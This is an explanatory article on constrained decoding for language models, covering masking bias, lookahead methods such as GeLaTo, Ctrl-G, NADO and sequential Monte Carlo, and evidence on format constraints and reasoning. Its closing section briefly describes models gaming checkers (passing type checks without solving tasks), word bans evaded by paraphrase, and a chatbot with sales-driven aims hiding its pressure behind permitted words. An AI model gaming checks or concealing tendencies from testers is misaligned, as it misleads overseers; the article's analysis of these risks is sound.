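The requirement that "classroom" appear applies to the finished text, but the model chooses one token at a time. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) traces the difficulty of such conditions to this mismatch. If length is no concern, any unfinished sentence can still go on to mention a classroom, so the only token a mask needs to block is the marker that ends the text.

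Blocking the end marker until all the required words have appeared guarantees that the text never ends without them, but not that it ends. Suppose the model has written "The students enjoy learning." and gives the end marker a probability of 0.95 and "classroom" 0.0001. Blocking the marker raises the probability of "classroom" only to 0.002, so the model will almost certainly start another sentence with some other word. In the middle of that sentence, the end marker has almost no probability, so blocking it has little effect. The model keeps writing until it happens to produce "classroom" or reaches the length limit.

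How long this takes depends on the word. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of producing it, only 0.7% of texts still lack it after 500 tokens. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the figure is 61%. The words in the Keyword2Text experiment were rarer still. At the rate they appeared without steering, only about 3% would appear within 500 tokens. Long texts can also become repetitive, which makes a new word less likely. Zhang and colleagues show a diffusion model that repeated the same "if" statement up to the length limit when a mask forced it to write from left to right.

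A mask can guarantee an outcome when every permitted path leads to it. Ma and Hu's second experiment, on logical proofs, is close to such a case. The models had to prove that three pigeons can't each have a hole to themselves if there are only two holes. They used resolution, which combines two statements at a time. For example, "A or B" follows from "A or x" and "B or not x". The proof is complete when it reaches a contradiction. None of the nine models produced a correct proof in 50 attempts without a mask, but all of them succeeded every time with a mask that permitted only valid steps.

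The mask does much more here than in chess because the number of possible statements is finite. If the checker also blocks repetitions, as Ma and Hu's design allows, the model has to keep deriving new statements, so it must eventually derive the contradiction, even if it picks its steps at random. But this can take a long time. With four pigeons and three holes, there were so many permissible steps that the runs could not finish until Ma and Hu also blocked needlessly long statements.

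Ordinary prose has no such property, since a text about students can go on forever without the word "classroom". A program can still force required words in by reserving space for them at the end, as Keyword2Text does. All the words are then guaranteed to appear within the limit, but the last ones may form a bare list after an unfinished sentence. Besides distorting the choice among valid texts, the mask treats all permitted tokens alike, so it doesn't favour words that lead towards "classroom".

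## Looking ahead to the finished text

A hard mask doesn't change the relative odds of the tokens it permits, so a token keeps its odds as long as it can lead to at least one valid ending, even if nearly every continuation would break the rule.

Suppose a text has two tokens. The model picks A as the first with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, the second tokens that give a valid text have a total probability of only 0.01, while after B every second token does. The mask permits both A and B, because a valid text can begin with either, so 90% of the masked texts begin with A. Among the valid texts that the model writes without a mask, A is rare:

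| First token | Probability of a valid text | Share of the model's valid texts | Share with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

A mask can distort how often each valid text appears, even when the model gives every text the same probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits under a rule that exactly one must be a 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time, but masking makes 100 appear half the time.

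Masking can produce nonsense in ordinary prose. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a LLaMA model continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. The masked model began words such as "mortgage" and "inflation", which the mask then cut off at "mortg" and "infl". When the researchers corrected the distribution, the model wrote that the Fed "will buy $100B in debt per month".

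### The exact rule

Let h be the chance that a partial text becomes valid if the model continues it without steering. In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. The probability that the model writes token x next and then goes on to finish a valid text is P(x)·h(text + x). Adding this up over all tokens gives h(text), the chance of success before the model has chosen x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x among the texts that turn out valid is therefore

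new P(x) = P(x)·h(text + x) / h(text)

For A, this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 0.083, as in the table. Over a whole text, the h in each step's numerator cancels the one in the next step's denominator. A valid text's final probability is its original probability divided by the chance of success at the start, so valid texts keep their relative odds. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies this formula as Doob's h-transform, a standard result about random processes that have to reach a given outcome.

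The rule adds log h(text + x) to the logit of each token x. This term is 0 for B and −4.6 for A. A hard mask approximates this by treating every positive h as 1.

The formula also distinguishes between the words in the classroom example. Suppose that after "The students enjoy" the model gives "camping" and "learning" a probability of 0.1 each and "classroom" 0.0001. The chance that the finished sentence contains "classroom" is 0.001 after "camping", 0.05 after "learning" and 1 after "classroom". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.0001, so "learning" becomes 50 times as likely as either of the others. This preference comes from the model's own probabilities and doesn't require a ConceptNet link.

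Of all the distributions that produce only valid texts, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model's distribution over whole texts. In the two-token example, the divergence is 2.2, compared with 4.1 for the mask. Meng, Lu and colleagues derive the same formula from this requirement in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, though they print the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which would make it infinite for any rule the model can break. They also derive a soft version for a user who wants, say, 80% of the texts to be about sports.

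### Why the chance of success is hard to compute

Computing h exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, and there is no general shortcut for the sum because each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens.

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by discarding every finished text that breaks the rule. The surviving texts have exactly the right distribution, but each takes 1/h attempts on average, where h is its value at the start, or about nine attempts in the example. In Keyword2Text's hard task, each keyword appeared in about 0.6% of texts without steering. If the five keywords appeared independently, a text with all of them would take about 130 billion attempts on average.

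### A simpler model for the future

GeLaTo computes the chance of success for a simpler model that imitates the language model. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model (HMM) for this. An HMM passes through a sequence of internal states, one per token. Each state has fixed probabilities for the token it produces and for the next state. Everything that follows depends only on the current state, so a program can calculate the probabilities of what comes next once per state instead of once per possible text.

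The rule takes the form of a finite automaton, a device that reads a text token by token and is always in one of a limited number of states. For the rule "the text must contain 'classroom'", the automaton needs two states, "missing" and "present". It starts in "missing", moves to "present" when it reads the word and stays there. It accepts the text if the automaton is in "present" at the end.

Let z be the HMM's current state, s the automaton's state and r the number of tokens left. The chance of success is

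h(z, s, r) = Σ T(z, z′)·E(z′, x)·h(z′, s′, r − 1)

where the sum runs over every next state z′ and every token x. T is the probability of moving from z to z′, E is the probability that z′ produces x, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading x. With no tokens left, h is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if not. The program starts there and works backwards.

Take an HMM with only two states, "leisure" and "school". From "leisure" it stays with probability 0.9 and moves to "school" with 0.1. From "school" it stays with 0.8 and moves to "leisure" with 0.2. "School" produces the word "classroom" with probability 0.2, and "leisure" never does. While the word is still missing, the chances are:

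| Tokens left | From "leisure" | From "school" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.266 |

For the last entry, the HMM stays in "school" with probability 0.8. There it can produce "classroom" at once or on the next token, so the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.328. If it moves to "leisure" instead, the chance is 0.02. The total is 0.8 × 0.328 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.266.

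Suppose "learning" puts the HMM in "school" with probability 0.9, and "camping" puts it in "leisure" with probability 0.9. With two tokens left, the chance of success is 0.245 after "learning" and 0.072 after "camping". GeLaTo multiplies the language model's probabilities by these values, which raises the ratio of "learning" to "camping" by a factor of 3.4.

Errors in how the HMM imitates the language model can change which valid text is written, but not whether the text is valid, provided the HMM gives at least one valid text a positive probability. If no continuation of the permitted length can satisfy the rule after a given token, h is exactly zero and the program blocks that token. As long as h is positive, at least one next token keeps it positive, so the program can still satisfy the rule within the permitted length.

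### What GeLaTo and Ctrl-G achieve

GeLaTo covered all the required words on CommonGen with an HMM of 4,096 states. It accepted any inflected form of a word, including forms of several tokens. The base model was a GPT-2-large that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's sentences but not on its word lists. The BLEU score of the steered sentences rose as the HMM approximated this model more closely.

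With this base model, GeLaTo's calculation was much faster than A\*esque's search. For four required words, GeLaTo took 22 seconds per sentence with 16 partial sentences in its beam, while A\*esque took 543. A\*esque was faster with a base model trained on word lists, taking about 10 seconds to GeLaTo's 22.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, which extends the method from required words to any rule written as a finite automaton. Ctrl-G also uses a larger HMM, with 32,768 states. Coverage on CommonGen stayed at 100%, and BLEU rose from 29.0 to 31.5. In one example, a sentence must end with "in the park". A tool that only masks tokens produced a broken phrase about something "heavily secured" and attached the ending to it. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

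They also tested Ctrl-G on story editing, using the 7-billion-parameter TULU2 as its base model and setting required phrases, a permitted range of word counts, or both. Every Ctrl-G output met its conditions. GPT-4, given the conditions in its prompt, met them 57% of the time when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. Human judges, who did not know the conditions, preferred GPT-4's continuations, rating them 4.40 out of 5 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G, but preferred Ctrl-G's filled gaps by 3.67 to 3.44. Newer models follow such instructions better than GPT-4 did, so the size of Ctrl-G's lead in meeting conditions is out of date, but a prompt still doesn't guarantee that the output will meet them.

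The HMM for TULU2 had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 million texts sampled from the base model. This takes a lot of computation at the start, but the same HMM then works for every rule. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), for example, uses a single HMM for all the constraints that guide a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

During generation, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the text's length, the automaton's size and the square of the number of HMM states. The automaton's size is the main obstacle to using long word lists. If the words can appear in any order, the automaton needs a state for every combination of words already present, which means 16 states for four single-token words but more than a million for 20. Lists of 500 words, which current chat models can handle by prompt alone, are far too long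 for this method.

### Learning the chance from samples

NADO, the system in Meng and colleagues' paper, trains a neural network to predict the chance that a partial text will satisfy the rule once it is finished. The base model writes many texts, and a program labels each finished text as valid or invalid. Every partial version of a text gets the same label as the finished one. If 50 of 1,000 continuations of "The students enjoy learning" contain "classroom", the prediction with the lowest training error is 0.05, which is the value the formula needs.

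The predicted chance before a token must also equal the average of the predicted chances after it, taken over all possible next tokens. Meng and colleagues add a penalty for violating this condition and prove a bound on the KL divergence from the ideal distribution. If every prediction is within 10% of the true value, the bound is 4.0 for a text of 20 tokens. If the predictions also meet this condition exactly, the bound falls to 0.19 at any length.

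NADO doesn't guarantee a valid text, because its network can give a positive chance of success to a text that can no longer succeed. On CommonGen's development set, NADO raised coverage from 8.5% to 96.1% for a base model that did not receive the required words, and from 87.0% to 97.1% for one that did. When Zhang and colleagues reran the version that received the words for their comparison with GeLaTo, 88.8% of its sentences contained all of them.

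NADO needs only a program that can judge finished texts. Meng and colleagues used a formality classifier to steer translations from Spanish, and the results scored higher for formality and were more similar to human translations than those of an earlier method. Each step takes at most about twice as long as with the base model alone. But a new kind of rule requires new training, and if the base model almost never satisfies the rule, there are few successes to learn from. In that case, Meng and colleagues sample from a partly trained NADO and correct for the difference in probability.

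### Correcting the distribution with more samples

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to draw from the model's own distribution over grammatical texts, such as valid database queries. ASAp, a method from 2024, starts like a mask, with an h of 1 for every partial text the grammar permits. As it writes, it records how much probability the grammar excludes at each step and lowers its estimates accordingly. In the two-token example, a single text that begins with A corrects the estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. A real language has far more possible beginnings, and each text corrects the estimates only for its own beginnings.

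Every output of ASAp is grammatical, but the distribution becomes exact only after unlimited samples. The method works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid text. When many errors are possible, ASAp has to encounter each one before it can avoid repeating it, as Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. Their method is faster but distorts the distribution somewhat.

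*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that, in tests from August 2026, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries. SHIM, the paper's alternative, took 3 to 4 seconds. SHIM trains a small correction to the mask once, in advance, and its memory use stays constant, while ASAp's grows with every token.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) takes another approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program keeps one valid text, repeatedly proposes another and switches to it with a probability that corrects for the bias in the proposals. In the two-token example, with masked texts as proposals, a standard version would always accept a switch from a text with A to one with B, but would accept only one in 100 proposed switches from B to A. In the long run, the text begins with A 8% of the time.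 If the program stops early, the text is still valid, but its distribution is closer to the mask's.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias while the model writes. It keeps several partial texts, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each particle by one token, usually with a mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask permitted.
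3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so promising ones multiply and others disappear.

With ten particles in the example, about nine begin with A. The mask then permits only 0.01 of the probability after A, so these nine have a combined weight of 0.09, while the one that begins with B has a weight of 1. A's expected share of the new set is 0.09/1.09, or 8%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten particles begins with B, in which case every output begins with A. With 50 particles, that chance is 0.5%.

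The distribution is therefore exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity, and the number needed for a good approximation can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the mask's. A particle that breaks a hard rule gets a weight of zero and is eliminated. If all of them fail, the program may have nothing to return. Lew and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as beam search. But beam search looks for the most probable text, which can be very short. With a large beam, it continued "The Fed says" with just "no".

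The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran unfinished Python programs on a test case and simulated the plans for which a model had to state the goal. With ten particles and open Llama models, accuracy was:

| Task | No steering | Grammar mask | Sequential Monte Carlo with checks |
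|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Python for data science | 21.3% | not used | 40.7% |
| Database queries | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from redrawing particles. Correcting the weights alone raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% but made no significant difference to the planning goals. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

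### Robot plans

A robot's plan must be in the right format, and its actions must be possible in the given order. For example, a robot can't put a plate in a closed dishwasher. A single automaton for both requirements would need a state for every combination of position in the text and condition of the room. For a typical household task, it would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, according to *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

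Meta-Ctrl, presented in August 2026, extends Ctrl-G with two automata. One reads tokens and checks the format, and the other reads whole actions, such as "open the dishwasher", and checks whether each is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. This separation reduces the total to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. It loses nothing because the format rule allows each action exactly one spelling in tokens.

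The researchers tested several versions with Llama-3-8B on 342 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household:

| Method | Reached the goal | Ran to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Format mask only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Search through the action automaton, without the model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Mask from both automata | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Lookahead with an untrained, uniform HMM | 90.7% | 97.7% |
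| Lookahead with a trained HMM | 90.4% | 97.7% |

With only a format mask, the model tended to write short plans that ran without errors but achieved nothing. The action rules account for most of the gain in the other rows, since even a search without the language model reached the goal 84% of the time. Looking ahead added about nine points over a mask with the same rules.

The trained HMM, which looks best in theory, was no better than the uniform one at reaching the goal. Some necessary actions, such as plugging in an appliance, never occurred in the roughly 100 million tokens that the researchers sampled from the model. An HMM that imitates the model faithfully gives these actions almost no probability, so it steers away from plans that need them.

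### Diffusion models

The calculation is exact within each step for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. These models predict each position separately, so choices that are valid individually can combine into invalid text. For example, "1." and ".1" are both numbers, but a model that picks the decimal point for both positions writes "..".

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) applies the same kind of backward recursion as Ctrl-G. The method doesn't need an HMM, because the model's separate predictions make the sum manageable. At each step, the program draws a complete text from exactly these predictions, restricted to valid texts. The model then keeps some of the tokens and predicts the rest again. The final text is always valid, but the distribution over final texts is approximate,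 because a choice at one step changes the predictions at the next.

The method made Dream-7B more accurate on a test of function calls, where a model has to request an action from another program in a fixed format. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most likely option, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Generation took less than 5% longer.

### Which rules fit, and whether DECIDER's could

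Finite automata work well for required and forbidden words, fixed phrases, word order, length limits, and combinations of these. They can handle nested brackets only up to a fixed depth, so the methods for grammars suit programming languages better. Sequential Monte Carlo can also use any program that scores unfinished text. Qualities such as style or persona have no simple logical definition. For these, NADO can learn from a classifier, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses an HMM to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the desired quality.

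Lookahead requires a condition on the finished text, but DECIDER's sentence rule scores the next word. The condition behind that rule is that every target word must appear, and Ctrl-G can use it directly. Related words then need no separate rule, because "learning" becomes more probable to the extent that the HMM predicts the target word "classroom" will follow.

A user who wants the related words for their own sake could require at least one ConceptNet neighbour of each target. Ctrl-G already accepts any listed form of a word, and a list of neighbours would work the same way. The target would need a separate condition, because otherwise the text could include "learning" instead of "classroom".

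Soft links are harder to handle because an automaton only accepts or rejects. The recursion can still use them if it multiplies E(z′, x) by exp(λ·I), where I is the rule's score for token x. This works because the score depends only on the token and the missing targets, which the automaton tracks. The result amounts to a constant bias with lookahead. DECIDER's own boost can't be used this way because it depends on the language model's probabilities for texts that don't exist yet.

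The total reward would also grow with every related word, so the highest-scoring text might repeat "learning" and put off "classroom" for as long as possible. To prevent this, the automaton could reward a neighbour only once per target. Each target would then have three states instead of two, or 81 combinations for four targets, still few enough for Ctrl-G. Neither DECIDER nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a rule.

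## When the text obeys the rule and still fails

Lookahead can ensure that a sentence contains "students", "enjoy" and "classroom", but the model can still write "The students do not enjoy the classroom", the opposite of what someone would want in a cheerful caption for a school brochure. A wrong ConceptNet link can also spoil a text, but this failure occurs even when every part of the system works as designed, because the rule covers only the words, not the meaning the user wants.

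### Required words, banned words and meaning

DECIDER's dialogue rule has the same weakness. It rewards the persona keyword "library" even in the reply "I've never had a library, I hate reading", which contradicts the profile sentence "I have a big library at home". The language model that Xu and colleagues used to measure consistency could detect the contradiction, but it scores finished replies, and the rule scores each word as the reply is being written.

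A model can obey a ban on a word and still express the same meaning with a paraphrase. Suppose a bank doesn't want its chatbot to promise profits, so it bans the word "guaranteed". After "A profit on this fund is", the model gives "guaranteed" a probability of 0.6, "certain" 0.3 and "possible" 0.1 (invented numbers). Removing "guaranteed" and rescaling the other probabilities raises "certain" to 0.75 and "possible" to 0.25. The chance of a false promise falls only from 0.9 to 0.75, because most of the freed probability goes to "certain". Even if the bank bans "certain" too, the model can still write that the profit is "something you can count on".

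The same ban blocks a sentence that the bank probably wants, "Returns are not guaranteed". An exception for "guaranteed" after "not" would permit that sentence, but it would also permit "Why settle for returns that are not guaranteed?", which implies that the bank's own returns are guaranteed.

A classifier or a second language model could check the meaning instead. Any guarantee would then cover only that model's output, which can be wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that systems can exploit or overfit the validators meant to check them.

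### Code that compiles and gives the wrong answer

Computer code makes the gap measurable, because a compiler can check the rule and tests can check the purpose. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, describe the problem with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- The model language contains the programs that the model writes with more than negligible probability.
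- The target language contains the programs that are wanted, which here means every valid program in a language such as TypeScript.
- The constrained language contains the programs that the constraint allows.

They measure alignment as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. "Alignment" has a much narrower meaning here than in AI safety. A constraint is sound if it allows only valid programs and complete if it allows all of them. It helps when it blocks errors the model would otherwise make, but hurts when it also blocks valid programs the model tends to write, because the model must then continue with text it gives a low probability.

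One test task asks for the number of even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) up to n. A model wrote a loop that called isPalindrome and defined that function further down, which TypeScript permits. The type checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested does not support calls to functions defined later in the file. With the constraint on, the checker blocked the rest of the name after "is", and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program passed the type check, but isNaN is false for every number in the loop, so both counts remain zero if the rest of the loop stays the same.

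The researchers compared constrained and unconstrained generation with six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. The unconstrained programs passed their tests significantly more often in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Gemma-2-2B solved 35.7% without it and 32.0% with it.

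Gemma-2-2B got stuck in 6.4% of its constrained attempts, reaching the limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes, compared with 0.1% of its other attempts. The checker also rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that compiled. The study therefore measures the harm from an incomplete checker more than the harm from constraints in general.

A second experiment separates the two. It uses TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which Biagiola and colleagues could write a complete grammar. They then removed single features from the grammar. The table gives the share of 100 documents, averaged over ten runs, that exactly matched the reference:

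| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because it made the most syntax errors. Banning the optional space before the equals sign lowered the largest model's score by 97%, although "foo= 1" and "foo = 1" mean the same thing in TOML. Nearly all of those runs hit the time or token limit, and the few that finished were valid. Banning comments or dotted keys did no harm. A rule-writer would hardly have guessed that banning the space would do more harm, so a constraint needs testing with the model that will use it.

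The model can also adapt to the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models further, with a reward for programs that passed the type checker. Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. Gemma-2-2B's gap nearly closed because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, while its constrained score stayed at about 32%. Since the reward depended on passing the type checker, the training could favour programs that passed without solving the task.

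Even perfect alignment in this sense would not guarantee a correct program. A function that returns zero for every input is valid TypeScript.

### Whether strict formats damage reasoning

A constraint can allow every correct answer and still interfere with the model's reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that requiring formats such as JSON made models worse at reasoning, and that stricter requirements generally made them worse still. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% when the prompt prescribed a JSON layout.

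That loss came from a request in the prompt, without a mask. Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that makes a service return valid JSON. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response. A model that writes from left to right can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet, so the order of the fields alone could explain a large loss. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers, JSON mode did about as well as free text, or better.

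In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the two conditions had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool or mention JSON. The score also depended on how answers were extracted from the responses. On one set of recorded free-text responses, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35%, a language model in 57% and a more flexible pattern in 61%.

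Kurt reran three tasks with Llama-3-8B and improved prompts. Structured output scored 78% on GSM8K, compared with 77% for unstructured output. It also led by 77% to 73% on last letters and by 44% to 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the 4-point lead is six answers and could be due to chance. The reruns are better evidence that structured output doesn't greatly reduce accuracy than that it improves it.

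#### Constraining only part of the output

Some constraints do limit reasoning, whatever the prompt. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider a grammar that permits only the answers "yes" and "no". The model must then answer with its first token, after one pass through a fixed number of layers. If the grammar lets it write intermediate steps first, each new token gives it another pass, which can build on what it has already written.

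Banerjee and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can tell in a single step, for networks of every size, whether a route leads from one point to another along one-way streets. The result assumes that two classes of problems are different, as most experts believe. A suitable transformer can answer the question if it is allowed enough intermediate steps. The proof covers only grammars that permit a finite number of outputs, so it doesn't apply to a JSON format with room for reasoning.

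CRANE therefore leaves the reasoning unconstrained. The model is prompted to put formulas between the markers << and >>, and the program applies the grammar only between them. On word problems with symbols in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a correct formula 29% of the time with the grammar on throughout, 29% with free reasoning and no grammar, and 38% with CRANE. When Llama-3.1-8B translated arguments into formal logic, the figures were 39%, 32% and 46%, in the same order. The grammar for the logic task allowed reasoning in comments, which may be why constraining the whole output did better there than free reasoning.

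This remedy weakens the guarantee, because the grammar is never applied if the model doesn't write the opening marker. With CRANE, 6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's formulas still had invalid syntax, compared with 1% when the grammar was on throughout. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a similar switch, in which a trigger token turns on the constraint once the reasoning is complete. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies its constraint after the marker that closes the model's reasoning, and states that the answer is left empty if the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning.

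#### Keeping the format out of the prompt

DECO-G, which Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, describe, goes further and doesn't tell the model about the format at all. The model receives only the task. A separate module receives the format, for example that the text must contain "The final answer is". Like Ctrl-G, the module looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, but it raises the estimated chance of success h to a power γ:

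new P(x) ∝ P(x)·h(text + x)^γ

With γ = 1, this is the lookahead rule. With γ = 2, the setting for the Qwen models, a token with half the chance of success of another loses three quarters of its relative weight instead of half. Deng and colleagues trained the hidden Markov model on more than a million answers to instructions, because text that a chat model produces without a prompt looks quite different from its answers. Their GSM8K results were:

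| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for the phrase | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Prompt asks for JSON | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| Hard constraint, phrase | 81.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Hard constraint, JSON | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Ctrl-G | 61.6% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| DECO-G | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

DECO-G has the highest score for each model, but this may have little to do with reasoning. When the prompt asked for JSON, only 66.9% of Qwen3-8B's outputs had the right format. If the rest were counted as wrong, the model solved about 92% of the problems it formatted correctly, the same as with DECO-G. By the same calculation, better formatting could explain DECO-G's whole lead over the plain prompt with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Only Qwen2.5-7B improves by more than formatting could explain, by about 3 points.

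DECO-G took 5.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.1 for the model alone and 10.7 for Ctrl-G. It was faster than Ctrl-G mostly because it used only the 200 most probable of the 4,096 hidden states at each step. Each new language model needs its own hidden Markov model, and the user may have to find a suitable γ by trial and error. In a second test, where models rated summaries, DECO-G agreed with human ratings only slightly better than the alternatives did.

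#### The dispute in 2026

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. It tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss.

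Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 points when it was only asked for a format but lost 15.9 with the mask, mostly in formats other than JSON. Newer models can therefore handle a request for a format, but a mask can still greatly lower a particular model's score.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend the mask in *Constrained Decoding* with a proof and more experiments. At each step of the correct answer, the model gives some total probability to the permitted tokens. Let Z be the product of these totals. The mask changes the correct answer's probability from P to P/Z, which is never lower than P because Z can't exceed 1. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.6 and the mask removes a tenth of the probability at only one step, the answer's probability rises to 0.67.

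The proof applies only when the rule permits the correct answer and the reasoning is already fixed. It therefore doesn't cover the palindrome program, where the checker rejected a correct solution, or cases where a mask covers the reasoning.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a second model extracted the answer from finished reasoning on the last-letter task. Masking invalid answers raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models compared. In their other tests, masks maintained or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stayed the same.

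Different scoring may explain part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so the mask can raise the score just by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring them.

As of October 2026, the evidence no longer supports the general claim that masks damage reasoning. A mask on the final answer is usually harmless or helpful if it permits the right answer in the form the model is most likely to produce. Rules that leave no room for reasoning limit which problems a model can solve. Researchers still disagree about how much a mask hurts performance when it covers the reasoning itself, and the effect seems to depend on the model and the format.

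#### Soft word rules

All of this evidence concerns fixed formats, and nearly all of it concerns hard masks. There is much less evidence on soft rules that favour certain words, as DECIDER's do. Xu and colleagues tested DECIDER on short scenes and conversation, which don't require the model to solve a problem. DECO-G comes closest to testing soft rules on reasoning, because it reweights tokens gently while the model reasons, but its mathematics test required only one fixed phrase.

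A soft rule leaves the correct answer possible, but it can still change a step of the reasoning. Suppose a rule favours the word "profit", and the model has written "To find the profit, subtract the costs from the". For the next word, the model gives "revenue" a probability of 0.8 and "profit" 0.2 (invented numbers). With α = 24, DECIDER's formula raises "profit" to 0.97, and the calculation goes wrong. Switching the rule on only after the reasoning, as CRANE does with a grammar, would avoid this, but no published work seems to have tested it with a soft word rule. Steering attention carries a similar risk, since a boost can draw attention away from the question.

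### Word rules as a safety measure

A checker changes a model's output but not its weights, so the model keeps its knowledge. If a mask bans the name of a poison, a user can ask for the recipe in another language or tell the model to use a code word. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also switch the checker off.

The same holds for any aims the model acquired in training. If training rewarded the bank's chatbot for sales, banning "guaranteed" doesn't reduce its tendency to pressure customers into buying, and it will do so in other words. A model that can act through software may also do harm using only permitted words, for example by writing a command that deletes the wrong folder.

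Testers who see only masked output may also conclude that the model has no harmful tendency, because the mask has removed the warning signs. They therefore need to test the model with the checker off as well. Using the checker's verdict as a reward in further training is also risky, because the model can learn to write text that passes the check without serving the check's purpose, as some of the type-checked programs did.

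The first argument for word rules is that people can read them in a way they can't read a model's weights. A compliance officer at the bank who knows nothing about neural networks could see that the ban on "guaranteed" also blocks the disclaimer. Testers can run the rule on thousands of sentences before release, and if something goes wrong later, they can use a log to find which condition changed which word.

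Rules are also easy to change. The bank could add an exception the same day and use different rules in different countries. It could reuse a word list with the next model once someone has matched the list to the new vocabulary. Retraining may alter behaviour unrelated to the problem and, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that the output will follow a formal rule.

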